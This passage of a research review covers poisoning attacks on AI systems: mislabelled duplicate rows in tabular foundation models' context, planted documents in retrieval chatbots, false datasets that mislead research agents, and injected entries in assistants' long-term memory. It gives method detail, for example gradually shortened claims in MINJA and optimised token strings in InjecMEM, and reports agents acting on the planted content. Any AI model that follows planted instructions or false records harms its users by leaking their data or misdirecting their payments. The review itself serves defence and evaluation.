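Since some false evidence will get through, operators can limit what the agent can do. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email should not have access to tools that the stranger may not use. Ordinary software can enforce this however the model responds. OWASP also suggests stricter limits on how many actions an agent may take while it handles untrusted content.

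A company could let an agent compare invoices and prepare a payment, but not send it. Limits like this reduce the possible damage but do not make the agent's choices correct. In the browser study, every button was a permitted action, so restricting the agent to permitted actions would not have prevented any errors.

A person can then approve the payment. OWASP recommends human checks before irreversible steps. The operator should choose these steps by their consequences, because the model's confidence is a poor guide. With a 95% confidence threshold, Jev 1.13 would have sent 349 of the 1,440 clean decisions to a person and still made 317 wrong clicks on the pages with false evidence.

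The person also needs to see the original records, because the agent's explanation may repeat the false claim. Chen and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of their own answers to consumer technology questions. For answers that recommended the attacker's product, the models' average rating was 0.61 out of 1, while that of a separate model that had not been told about the attack was 0.30. If the agent wrongly reports that A is greater than B, a person who sees only that report may approve the click, but can catch the mistake if the records are also shown and list A as 2 and B as 3.

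## A false row in a table the model consults for each prediction

Some systems keep a store of reference records and consult it for every answer. A false record can therefore affect answer after answer, whereas a false comment read by a browsing agent doesn't carry over to its next task on another page. The next answer may depend on a newly added record, so setting, storage and use can be seconds apart. The model only reads the store, unlike an assistant that writes its own notes, so an attacker needs a way to write to the records, either directly or through a feed that supplies them.

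### How a tabular foundation model uses a table

Suppose a lender has a table of past loans. Each row gives an applicant's income, debts and age, and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Traditionally, the lender would train a model on the table, and the finished model would make predictions without it.

A tabular foundation model doesn't need this training because its developer has already trained it, mostly on artificial tables, to predict a missing label from a set of labelled rows. The lender gives it the past loans and a new application together, and it returns a probability for each label. Researchers call the labelled rows the model's context. The model's weights don't change, so all its information about this lender's customers comes from the context.

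### One row copied with the wrong label

Alparslan (November 2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two current models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5. The attacker wants the model to give one case the wrong label and knows the details of that case in advance, perhaps because it is the attacker's own application. The attacker can overwrite rows in the table but has no access to the model and doesn't need to know how it works. The attacker replaces one to five randomly chosen rows with exact copies of the target case that carry the wrong label.

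The study used 30 public datasets with two possible labels and only numerical measurements. The contexts held between 432 and 2,400 rows, so five planted rows made up at most 1.2% of a context. Without an attack, TabICL labelled 1,307 of the 1,480 target cases correctly and TabPFN labelled 1,316 correctly. Alparslan counted how many of these correct labels became wrong when the rows were planted. For comparison, Alparslan trained three conventional models on the same altered tables: a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), CatBoost (a series of trees that correct each other's errors) and a logistic regression (a single weighted sum).

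| Planted rows | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

The effect varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On a set of credit records, one planted row flipped only 3% of TabICL's correct predictions to wrong ones and 15% of TabPFN's. Three rows raised these rates to 90% and 73%, respectively. An attacker who can write one row can often write three, so a model's resistance to a single row offers little protection.

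As a control, Alparslan planted the same copies with the true label. Across both models and all 30 datasets, these copies made only one correct prediction wrong. A single true copy also corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's. The harm therefore comes from the false label rather than the presence of a copy.

The attack hardly changed the model's other predictions. Alparslan measured performance on the remaining cases by AUC, which is 1 if a model ranks every case of one label above every case of the other, and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. The average AUC moved by at most 0.001, so a lender that monitors only overall performance would not notice the attack.

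The study tested one defence, which checks whether any row in the context exactly matches the new case. It found every planted row, but also flagged 2% of ordinary cases on average, and 29% in a mammography dataset that contains many identical genuine rows. An attacker could probably evade it by changing the income in the planted row by one euro. Alparslan acknowledges that a near copy would escape the check, but did not test how well near copies work as an attack.

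### Why one row can outweigh two thousand

TabPFN makes its decision by a weighted vote. It gives each context row a weight, the weights add up to 1, and:

probability of a label = sum of the weights of the rows that carry it

Among the cases that a single planted row could turn, the wrong label started with 11% of the weight on average. The planted row took 31%, which is not a majority. But the genuine rows with the wrong label also gained, from 11% to 45%:

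0.31 + 0.45 = 0.76

So the planted row changed how much the other rows counted. Three copies of it together held 72% of the weight. TabICL instead turns each row into a list of numbers, and the planted row pulled the new case's list towards those of the wrong class.

The random forest's result follows from how it samples the data. Each of its 100 trees trains on a random draw of n rows from a table of n rows, with repeats allowed. The chance that a tree's draw includes the planted row is:

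1 − (1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 63%

Each tree keeps splitting its data until every group contains only one label. If nothing else in the table matches the target case, every tree that drew the planted row mislabels the target, and those trees make up 63% of the forest, enough to decide a majority vote. A logistic regression fits one boundary to the whole table, so a single row barely moves it. Logistic regression was also the least accurate model without an attack, with an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

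Genuine evidence can outweigh the planted row. For seventeen target cases, the table held an exact genuine duplicate with the true label, and one planted row did not flip the prediction for any of them. Alparslan concludes that the models reason soundly from forged evidence, since they cannot check whether a label is true.

### Why the row acts at the next prediction

A false row can also corrupt a random forest, so the weakness is not new, but the row can take effect sooner in a model that consults the table for each prediction. If the lender retrains a random forest once a month, a false row planted today has no effect until the next training run. Staff have until then to find it, and developers often check and archive training data before they use it.

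A tabular foundation model can also work from a frozen context, which is a fixed, checked copy of the table. The attacker then has to add the false row before the copy is made. With a live context, the model reads the current table for each prediction. A clerk who records finished loans could add a false row with their own income, debts and age and the label "repaid", apply for a loan, and delete the row once the answer arrives.

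This attack doesn't change the model's weights, so a hash of them would stay the same. The attack would change a hash of the table, but so does every genuine loan a colleague records.

Some systems pass the model only the rows most similar to the new case, because the whole table is too large. An exact copy of the new case is then certain to be among them. There are fewer genuine rows to offset it, but they are the ones most similar to the new case. Alparslan did not measure whether the smaller number of genuine rows or their greater similarity has the stronger effect.

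### Training data or input data under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines training data and input data separately, and a context row has features of both. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to train a system "through fitting its learnable parameters" (point 29). Input data are data the system receives or acquires, "on the basis of which the system produces an output" (point 33).

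The wording favours treating context rows as input data. A tabular foundation model's learnable parameters are its weights, which the lender's table does not change. The model receives the table along with the application and bases its output on both. On this reading, the training data are the artificial tables the developer used.

The argument for treating the rows as training data is that the model uses them as examples to predict which applicants will repay. If the lender trained a random forest on the same table, every row would be training data, and a false row would do the same harm. It would be odd if the lender could avoid the rules on training data by switching software. But anyone who argues this has to explain why the phrase about fitting parameters doesn't exclude the rows. Alparslan describes the context as lying between the two categories and leaves the legal classification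 open.

Whether context rows count as input data matters most for data quality. For high-risk systems, the rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page require providers to manage the origin and labelling of training, validation and testing data, and to keep these data as free of errors as possible. These duties do not cover input data. If context rows are input data, a provider could satisfy Article 10 with well-documented artificial tables, and the article would not cover the lender's own records, except any that the provider uses for testing.

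The choice matters less for security. Article 15(5), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks on the training data set and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A planted row fits one of these descriptions. However, the paragraph's general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties", and a clerk whose job is to record loans may not be one.

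The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions and Article 15 unchanged. It added that a high-risk system covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in that law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I.

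### Two conditions for a planted document

Many chatbots look up documents in much the same way. *RAG Chatbot*, documentation from Austria's telecoms regulator RTR, describes a program that retrieves relevant sources, adds them to the user's question, and has a language model generate an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a company add new information without retraining the model.

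A planted document works only if the program retrieves it and its text then sways the answer. Suppose a shop's chatbot searches a store of 10,000 documents and gives the model the five most similar to the customer's question. A customer asks how many days they have to return a laptop, and the true answer is 30. A planted note that says "Returns: 90" might rank too low to be retrieved. A note that repeats the likely question and then states that customers have 90 days would probably rank high, and it supplies an answer. A note that only repeats the question would be retrieved but would not sway the answer. In a table, an exact copy with a false label meets both conditions.

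Zou, Geng and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2025) and called for work on defences. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues report in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) that the attack succeeded almost every time against systems without defences. A later attack needed only one planted document per question.

In August 2026, Apurba and colleagues tested a defence for a program that looks for attacks in network traffic. The program converts each new connection into a short description, retrieves the five most similar past records from a store of 2,000, and asks a language model to assign one of ten labels. The researchers copied records of attacks into the store and relabelled the copies as benign.

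The defence compares each retrieved record with the typical record for every label. A relabelled attack still resembles other attacks, so the defence moves it down the ranking. The table gives the average F1 score across the ten labels.

| Planted records, as a share of the store | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
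| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

When the planted records equalled 30% of the store, the program kept 62% of its clean performance without the defence and 57% with it, though the study describes the 57% as "recovered". The defence made no real difference when planted records equalled 5% of the store, and slightly reduced performance above that. Apurba and colleagues suggest that moving suspicious records down the list also reorders the rest and can displace useful ones.

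The program was also weak to begin with (a conventional classifier scored 0.678 on the same traffic), so these results may not apply to a retrieval system that works well. The researchers calibrated the defence on a clean store, which an operator could not do if the store already contained false records.

Planting one or two records did not change the score. None of the planted records was a copy of a particular test connection, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker targeting one specific connection.

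### False datasets for research agents

Anyone can publish a dataset on an open website, and AI agents now fetch such data for research. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested what happens when one of these datasets is false. For each of five topics, such as police traffic stops in Philadelphia and the safety of self-driving cars, they made two false versions of genuine data, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. They invented or altered records and wrote a misleading description for each file.

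The team tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). A researcher who had not made the false data wrote the requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. To avoid spreading misinformation, the team kept the files private and built a search tool that made them look public to the agents. The agents had instructions to use this tool first, which may have made them somewhat more likely to find the files.

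In 450 runs, the agents fetched the false dataset 84% of the time. In 49.6% of runs, the final report relied on it without any caveat:

0.496 / 0.842 ≈ 0.59

Once an agent had fetched the file, the attack fully succeeded about 59% of the time. Across all runs, the rate was 62% for Gemini, 55% for Claude and 31% for Codex. Both false versions worked about equally well. The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to poor methods.

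More critical instructions reduced the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%, but did not reliably help the agents recognise the false data. Much of the drop came from agents that never fetched the false file or left it out of their analysis, often because it did not suit the more detailed request. In some runs, an agent had both the genuine and the false dataset and doubted the genuine one because the false file's description criticised the genuine data.

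Gyevnár and colleagues then had the agents audit each dataset before using it. The agents looked for publications that cite the data, signs of use such as download counts, odd statistics, disagreement with related datasets, and evidence of deliberate manipulation. With the audit, no report relied on the false data without a caveat, though in 8.7% of runs the report still included some false results with a warning. The agents also wrongly rejected genuine data in three of 150 runs. Disagreement with other datasets and odd statistics were the best predictors of a high-risk rating. Download counts are weaker evidence because most of the websites in the study count the owner's own downloads.

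All five topics are socially contested, and the agents might have firmer expectations about a question in physics. But fewer people could recognise false physics data.

### Defences and what they cost in freshness

A live store is useful because new records affect predictions immediately. Many defences delay new records, so an operator has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

Restricting who can edit the table does not delay records from people who keep their access. Alparslan recommends treating permission to edit the table as permission to change the model's predictions, and giving read-only access to everyone who does not record cases. The same applies to the programs that collect the rows. These restrictions would not stop the clerk in the loan example, who needs write access. Requiring a colleague to approve each row would make the clerk's attack harder, but the model could not use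 a new row until the colleague had approved it.

The lender could also make every new row wait a week before the model may use it. This stops an attacker who learns the target's details only when the application arrives, as long as the lender decides within the week. The clerk knows their own details in advance, so they can plant the row a week before applying. The wait gives staff a chance to find the row, so the delay helps most if somebody checks the waiting rows.

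A delay does more harm when the subject changes quickly. Loans take years to repay, so a lender may lose little by ignoring the past week's records. But a program that looks for network attacks could miss a new method for a week after analysts record the first example. Alparslan contrasts live and frozen contexts but does not measure how much accuracy a frozen one loses, so an operator would have to test different delays on its own records.

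A less strict version uses new rows immediately but makes each prediction twice, with and without the past week's rows. If the two predictions differ, a person decides. Most cases would still benefit from fresh data, but those that depend on new information would take longer. None of these studies tested this approach.

Recording provenance takes storage but almost no time. Alparslan recommends logging the context behind each prediction, along with its source, so that the log still shows a row after it is deleted. Copying a 2,400-row context for each of 1,000 predictions a day would store 2.4 million rows daily. Keeping every version of each row, with the times it was added and removed, would let an investigator reconstruct any context from far less data. New records would be delayed only if the operator also checked each record's source before accepting it, as the research agents did in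 their audit.

Requiring several records to agree works better when the attacker can plant only one. Apurba and colleagues also hid commands in retrieved records. When the model saw one such record alone, the command changed the label in 35% to 55% of cases, depending on its wording. With four clean records alongside, the rate was 0.6% to 2.4%. But three false rows were enough to change almost every prediction in Alparslan's tests, so the agreeing records have to come from sources that one attacker cannot control. The rule also delays the use of genuine new information, because the first record of a new kind of fraud has no others to agree with it.

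If a false row gets through, removing it is easier than repairing a model that trained on it. The model's weights never changed, so the row stops affecting predictions once it is deleted. Restoring yesterday's copy of the whole table would also delete every genuine row added since, whereas a full history of each row lets the operator remove only the false one. Neither method reverses decisions the model has already made. The lender has to use its log to find every prediction whose context included the false row, run each one again without it, and decide what to do about any loans it has already paid out.

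## False entries in an AI assistant's long-term memory

Unlike a tabular model, which only reads its table, many AI assistants save facts, preferences and records of past work in agent memory and read them again in later sessions. An attacker therefore only has to send an email, which the assistant can read on Monday and use as a reference value for what it does on Friday.

### How an email becomes a memory

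Suppose an assistant manages a user's inbox, and an attacker sends an email claiming that the user's colleague Anna has a new address. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe a similar attack. It goes through five steps:

1. The assistant reads the email, as it reads every email that arrives.
2. Its language model judges whether the email contains anything worth keeping. The developer's rule for this is often vague, such as "save important information".
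3. The assistant's software writes a note with Anna's supposed new address to the memory store.
4. On Friday, the user asks the assistant to send Anna a contract. The software searches the store for notes similar to the request and adds the best matches to the model's input.
5. The model follows the note and sends the contract to the attacker.

The attacker controls only the email, but its wording affects almost every later step. The model is likely to save a fact that looks useful, and the saved note ranks high in the search if its words resemble a future request. By the last step, the model usually cannot tell that the note came from a stranger. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored note came from.

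A planted document in a chatbot's library has to be retrieved and then sway the answer. A false memory must first be saved:

chance of harm = chance of saving × chance of retrieval once saved × chance that the model acts on it once retrieved

Torres and colleagues gave five published memory systems a simulated working week of emails and meetings, and ran each system with four language models. They tried 16 attacks by email or calendar invitation. On average, the systems saved about 98% of the planted messages, and the agents acted on them about 60% of the time. Two systems that rewrite messages before saving them sometimes lost the planted part. A system that stores examples of past tasks had the lowest rate of harmful action, 28%, because the model treats those examples as less authoritative than facts.

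### An ordinary user of a shared memory

In MINJA, the best-known attack of this kind, the attacker needs no email and can only ask the agent questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent, such as a hospital's assistant for searching medical records, whose users all share one memory. The attacker is one of those users. Each memory record contains a question and the agent's reasoning. For every new question, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records as examples to imitate.

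The attacker wants the agent to look up patient B whenever a clinician asks about patient A. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data are now saved under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and stores the exchange in memory. The attacker then asks more questions about A, shortening the claim each time, and the agent keeps switching to B because it imitates the stored exchanges. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about A, each paired with reasoning that switches to B, and a clinician's question closely matches them.

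Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, using nine victim-target pairs in each test. For each pair, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones.

| Agent | Model | Attack questions that produced the false reasoning | Later victim questions that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records (MIMIC-III data) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records (eICU data) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
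| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| General knowledge questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| General knowledge questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Insertion success averaged 98.2%, and later success averaged 76.8%. But the medical agent's memory started with only four harmless records, and the other agents' memories started empty. None of the harmless questions that followed mentioned the victim. When the researchers raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, later success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the MIMIC-III data but stayed at about 98% for the shopping agent.

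### Why genuine memories can weaken the attack

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested the MINJA attack on a medical agent that had already been in use for a while. Its memory held six genuine records, two of them about the victim. The attack succeeded about 6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 0% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 62% and 53% when the memory was empty.

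The agent retrieved only three records for each question, so the two genuine ones about the right patient left little room for false ones. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini recovered to 20% when the agent retrieved five records and 38% when it retrieved ten. By then the researchers had planted four prompts alongside the six genuine records, so retrieving ten probably returned the entire memory.

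Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder in a real hospital with millions of records. But their attack was weaker than the original in several ways. They used one pair of patients and planted two to four prompts, whereas Dong and colleagues planted 15 for each pair. Sunil and colleagues also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which favours questions that contain the same patient number and little else.

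Together, the two studies suggest that genuine records about the victim protect against this attack better than a large number of unrelated records. If so, a patient the hospital has treated for years is safer than a new one.

### A single message with a hidden string

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that needs only one message, whereas MINJA takes many questions. The attacker types the message in or passes it to the agent through a compromised tool. The first part of the message is a long list of words on the target subject, such as "fever", "cough" and "chest pain" for health, so that the saved record matches many later questions on that subject. The second part is a short string of tokens that makes the model give a reply the attacker has chosen.

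A computer search finds the string by swapping tokens in and out and keeping the changes that make the chosen reply more probable. The attacker can't know which other notes will surround the string, so the search averages over 13 sample inputs of different lengths, with the string in different positions. The search requires access to the model's weights, so the attack suits agents built on open models.

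The researchers first filled the memory with conversations on 19 subjects, then planted one message and added more unrelated conversations. They tested a memory system called MemoryOS with a 7-billion-weight model from the Qwen2.5 family:

overall success = 0.465 retrieved × 0.766 obeyed once retrieved ≈ 0.356

On a second system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. The planted record came up less often over time, for 61% of first questions on its subject but only 35% across the first 50. When the memory also held real conversations from a public collection, the attack succeeded on 46% of health questions and 41% of finance questions, though this test counted only the first question after planting.

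Tian and colleagues chose an insult as the reply so that their experiment would not produce dangerous advice, but any user would notice it. The string also transferred poorly between models. One made for the 7-billion-weight model never worked on the 3- and 14-billion-weight models of the same family, although a string made for two sizes at once worked on them 37% and 64% of the time.

A memory system that rewrites text before saving it would probably destroy such a string. It would be less likely to remove Anna's false address, because a good summary of an email about a new address includes the address.

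### Notes the agent writes about its own work

An agent can also save an attacker's claim without saving the message that contained it. Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which text gets into memory: the agent may follow an explicit command to save something, apply a standing rule about what is worth keeping, summarise a long session, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In the last two cases the agent writes about its own work, and the attacker's text does not have to mention memory.

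Agents summarise a session when it ends or becomes too long for the model's input. The model tends to treat repeated statements as important, so an attacker can repeat a claim in several wordings across the material the agent reads. The attacker can also pad the text until the session reaches the input limit, which ensures that the claim is present when the agent writes its summary.

Procedures can do more damage because the agent follows them step by step. If a planted instruction makes an agent upload a copy of a report to an outside address during a task, and the agent saves that task as a procedure, the upload becomes one of its steps. HERMES, one of the agents in the study, also revises its procedures after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so each successful upload would further entrench that step.

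In June 2026, Dash and colleagues tested HERMES and another publicly available agent, OpenClaw, on 3,240 cases. The table shows the share of attacks that reached memory, and then the share of those saved entries that influenced a later session.

| Attack | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to save | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
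| Repeated claim that ends up in a summary | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
| False fact that looks useful | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Not supported | 58.3% / 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same language model, so the gap comes from the software around it. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, which helps it with long projects but also makes it easier to attack. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

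The figures might differ with another model. The researchers also pasted the text of emails and web pages into the agent's input and labelled it as untrusted, whereas a working agent would fetch it with a tool and might see no such label.

### Companies that wanted to be remembered

Businesses have already tried to add entries to the memory of people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant and submits a ready-written prompt. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning".

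Its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. These were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one was a computer security company. Some prompts contained full marketing copy. Free software for adding such buttons to a website is easy to find, and its makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

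Microsoft's count is good evidence that companies tried to plant instructions in assistants' memories, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any assistant later recommended a company because of it. The researchers say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several earlier tricks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. The count may also be too low, because it covers only links sent by email.

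In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a hypothetical scenario with a longer delay. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where hidden text names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company. Forcepoint, which sells protection against such attacks, invented the user, the provider and its web address, but says its researchers built working attacks.

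### Weeks between the entry and the harm

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources collected up to July 2026, divides attacks on agents into six stages. The attacker inserts harmful content, the agent comes across it, and the model interprets it. The content is activated when the agent acts on it. Its effects may then persist or spread, and finally defenders detect and repair the damage. A false memory also has to persist before activation. For example, Anna's false address enters memory on Monday and has no effect until the user wants to email her.

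An attacker can choose what activates the false entry. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory planted by a single email. The memory has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as money or health, and then it makes the agent send private information to the attacker. A tester who asks about other subjects would see nothing wrong.

The delay makes the cause hard to find. The log of Friday's session contains an honest request, a note from memory and an email to the wrong address, but not Monday's message. An investigator can identify the bad note by removing notes one at a time and repeating the request. If the note has no recorded source, they then have to search everything the assistant read before Friday.

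By then the evidence may be gone, because an attacker can edit a web page after the assistant has read it, and companies delete old logs. Microsoft's suggested search for suspicious links in an organisation's email covers at most 30 days of raw data. In Forcepoint's scenario, that could be slightly too short to find the visit that planted the entry.

### Checking an entry before saving it

The most obvious defence is to screen what goes into memory, and researchers have measured this defence more than any other. A screen that looks for commands works best on attacks that contain them. Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two versions, one that gave commands and a polite one that stated false facts or made requests. When they asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection, it detected 85% of the commanding versions and 6% of the polite ones.

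Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors and got similar results. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help.

Stricter screens reject more honest entries. The table shows results from three studies.

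| Screen | Effect on attacks | Harmless items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o told to flag any potential risk, medical questions (MIMIC-III) | Caught 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| The same instruction, shopping questions | Caught 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| PromptArmor, mixed tasks | Caught 68% | 1% |
| Three common detectors against InjecMEM | Reduced success from 36% to between 27% and 30% | Under 1% |
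| Filter for improbable text against InjecMEM | Reduced success to zero | 72% |

In the MIMIC-III test, Dong and colleagues raised the number caught to 131 of 135 by describing the exact trick to the model. The same kind of instruction caught none of the attacks on the shopping agent. The filter in the last row uses perplexity, as described earlier for language models, to detect improbable text. To stop every attack, Tian and colleagues had to set it so strictly that the assistant would have had little useful memory left.

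Scoring entries for trustworthiness may block harmless ones or admit malicious ones. Sunil and colleagues had the agent's own model help to score candidate entries from 0 to 1 and saved only those with high scores. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151, of which 54 were malicious. It gave all 82 a perfect score, so filtering by the same score at retrieval would not have removed any of the malicious entries.

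A more detailed scoring rule shows how an entry as ordinary as a new address can get through. The middle of three policies that Torres and colleagues tested calculates:

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The policy calculates an entry's risk as type × (1 − origin) and rejects the entry if the result is 0.6 or more. Type is 1.0 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact details. Origin is 1.0 for the user's own statements, 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. An instruction in an untrusted email scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. Anna's new address scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and it would score only 0.1 even from an unknown source. The policy also requires an entry to be useful enough, but a colleague's address easily meets that requirement. With this policy, most of the attacks on most models still reached memory.

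The researchers acknowledge choosing the weights by intuition. Under their strictest policy, one model checks directly whether an entry could redirect messages or leak information, and a second model checks whether the attacker has manipulated the first. This policy reduced the share of attacks that reached memory to 15% on average with three of the language models, but 77% still reached memory with Llama 3.1 8B.

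Screening the memories again at retrieval, in light of the user's request, brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama. It reduced performance on ordinary work only slightly. In the memory system that the paper reports in most detail, answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones, and the score usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and one who did could tailor entries to its checklist.

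In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, poisoned memories corrupted between 55% and 67% of answers without a defence and still corrupted 27% with memory sanitisation. Entries from tools or other agents did more harm than entries from users.

### Asking the user

An assistant could ask its user to approve new entries. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, Forcepoint proposes asking when a new entry contradicts an old one, and treating payment details and security contacts as especially sensitive. Anna's new address would contradict the stored one, so the assistant would ask the user, who could phone her. An entry for ABC Travel Support would not contradict anything if the memory contained no other travel provider.

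When the assistant asks the user to confirm a memory entry, it has to show the original text and its source. "Save Anna's new address?" sounds harmless, but "An outside sender says that Anna's address has changed" gives the user a reason to check. Asking about every entry would probably teach people to click "yes" without reading. None of these studies measured how many false entries users would catch or how many genuine ones they would refuse.

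### Source labels that survive a summary

Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of each entry and using it when the agent retrieves memories, but they did not test this. Labeling the source is difficult when a summary combines information from several sources. For example, a user might tell the assistant that a trip starts on Tuesday, and a web page might falsely claim that ABC Travel Support is the official provider. If the assistant saves both statements in one summary labeled "user", it treats the false claim as if it came from the user. If the label is "web page", the assistant may later ignore the correct date.

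Each claim therefore needs its own label, and a claim drawn from several sources should get the label of the least trusted one. The model that writes the summary is poorly suited to assigning labels, because models cannot reliably identify where a statement in a mixed input came from. An agent could instead summarise the user's messages and outside material separately, so that ordinary software can attach the correct label. The summaries would then lose some connections between the two.

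An accurate label of a text's origin can still be misleading. When someone clicks one of the buttons that Microsoft found, the assistant receives, as the user's own message, a prompt written by the company behind the button. The scoring rule above then sets origin to 1.0 and risk to zero, whatever the prompt contains. To detect this, the software would have to record that the text came through a link instead of being typed by the user.

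### Separate stores and expiry dates

MINJA depends on a memory that the attacker and the victim share. Dong and colleagues point out that giving each user a separate store blocks it unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. With separate stores, though, a hospital's assistant can no longer learn from questions that other staff have asked. Separate stores also don't stop the attacks that use the email about Anna or the buttons, because those attacks write to the victim's own memory.

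Expiry dates limit how long a false entry stays in memory. If entries expired after two weeks, the ABC Travel Support entry would be deleted before the flight was cancelled, but Anna's false address would still be there on Friday. An attacker who can choose when to plant an entry can also do so just before the victim needs it. Short expiry dates also delete true facts, such as a food allergy, so they make more sense for outside claims that the user has never confirmed.

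Summarizing a claim can postpone its expiry. If entries expire after two weeks, and the assistant repeats a claim in a new summary on day 13, the claim lasts another two weeks when the software dates the summary from that day. The software therefore has to take the expiry date from the original source. Sunil and colleagues built a system in which old entries gradually lose trust, but their tests could not show whether it works, because in one run the memory stayed empty and in the other every saved entry, good or bad, started with a perfect trust score.

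### Deleting everything that came from a bad entry

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they do not recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. This suits an assistant that keeps a short list of facts. It is not enough once the assistant has used a false fact to write other notes:

false address → project summary → procedure for sending contracts

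If the user deletes only the first entry, the procedure can still send the next contract to the attacker. A false row in a lender's table produces no further rows, so removing it is enough to protect later predictions. To clean a memory, the software needs a record of which notes were in the model's input each time it wrote a new one. It can then use that record to find everything that depends on the bad entry, directly or through other notes, and delete or rewrite it.

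Such a record shows everything that could have influenced a note, which is usually far more than what actually influenced it. The problem is worst for an agent like HERMES because it loads its saved memory at the start of every session, so every note written after the false entry would count as suspect. The operator could restore a copy of the memory from before Monday, but would lose the week's genuine notes. If the original emails and pages still exist, the assistant can process them again, leaving out the bad email or page, and rebuild most of the lost notes.

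Truong-Le and colleagues list memory clean-up among the ways to repair an agent. Across all the attacks in their review, they found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 in which somebody had directly assessed the match. Memory poisoning now has its own entry, ASI06, in OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for agents (InstaTunnel, *Agentic Memory Poisoning*, 2026), but none of the memory studies measured how well clean-up works. A simple test would be to plant a false address, let the agent work for a simulated week, remove the entry and everything linked to it, and count how many later emails still go to the attacker.
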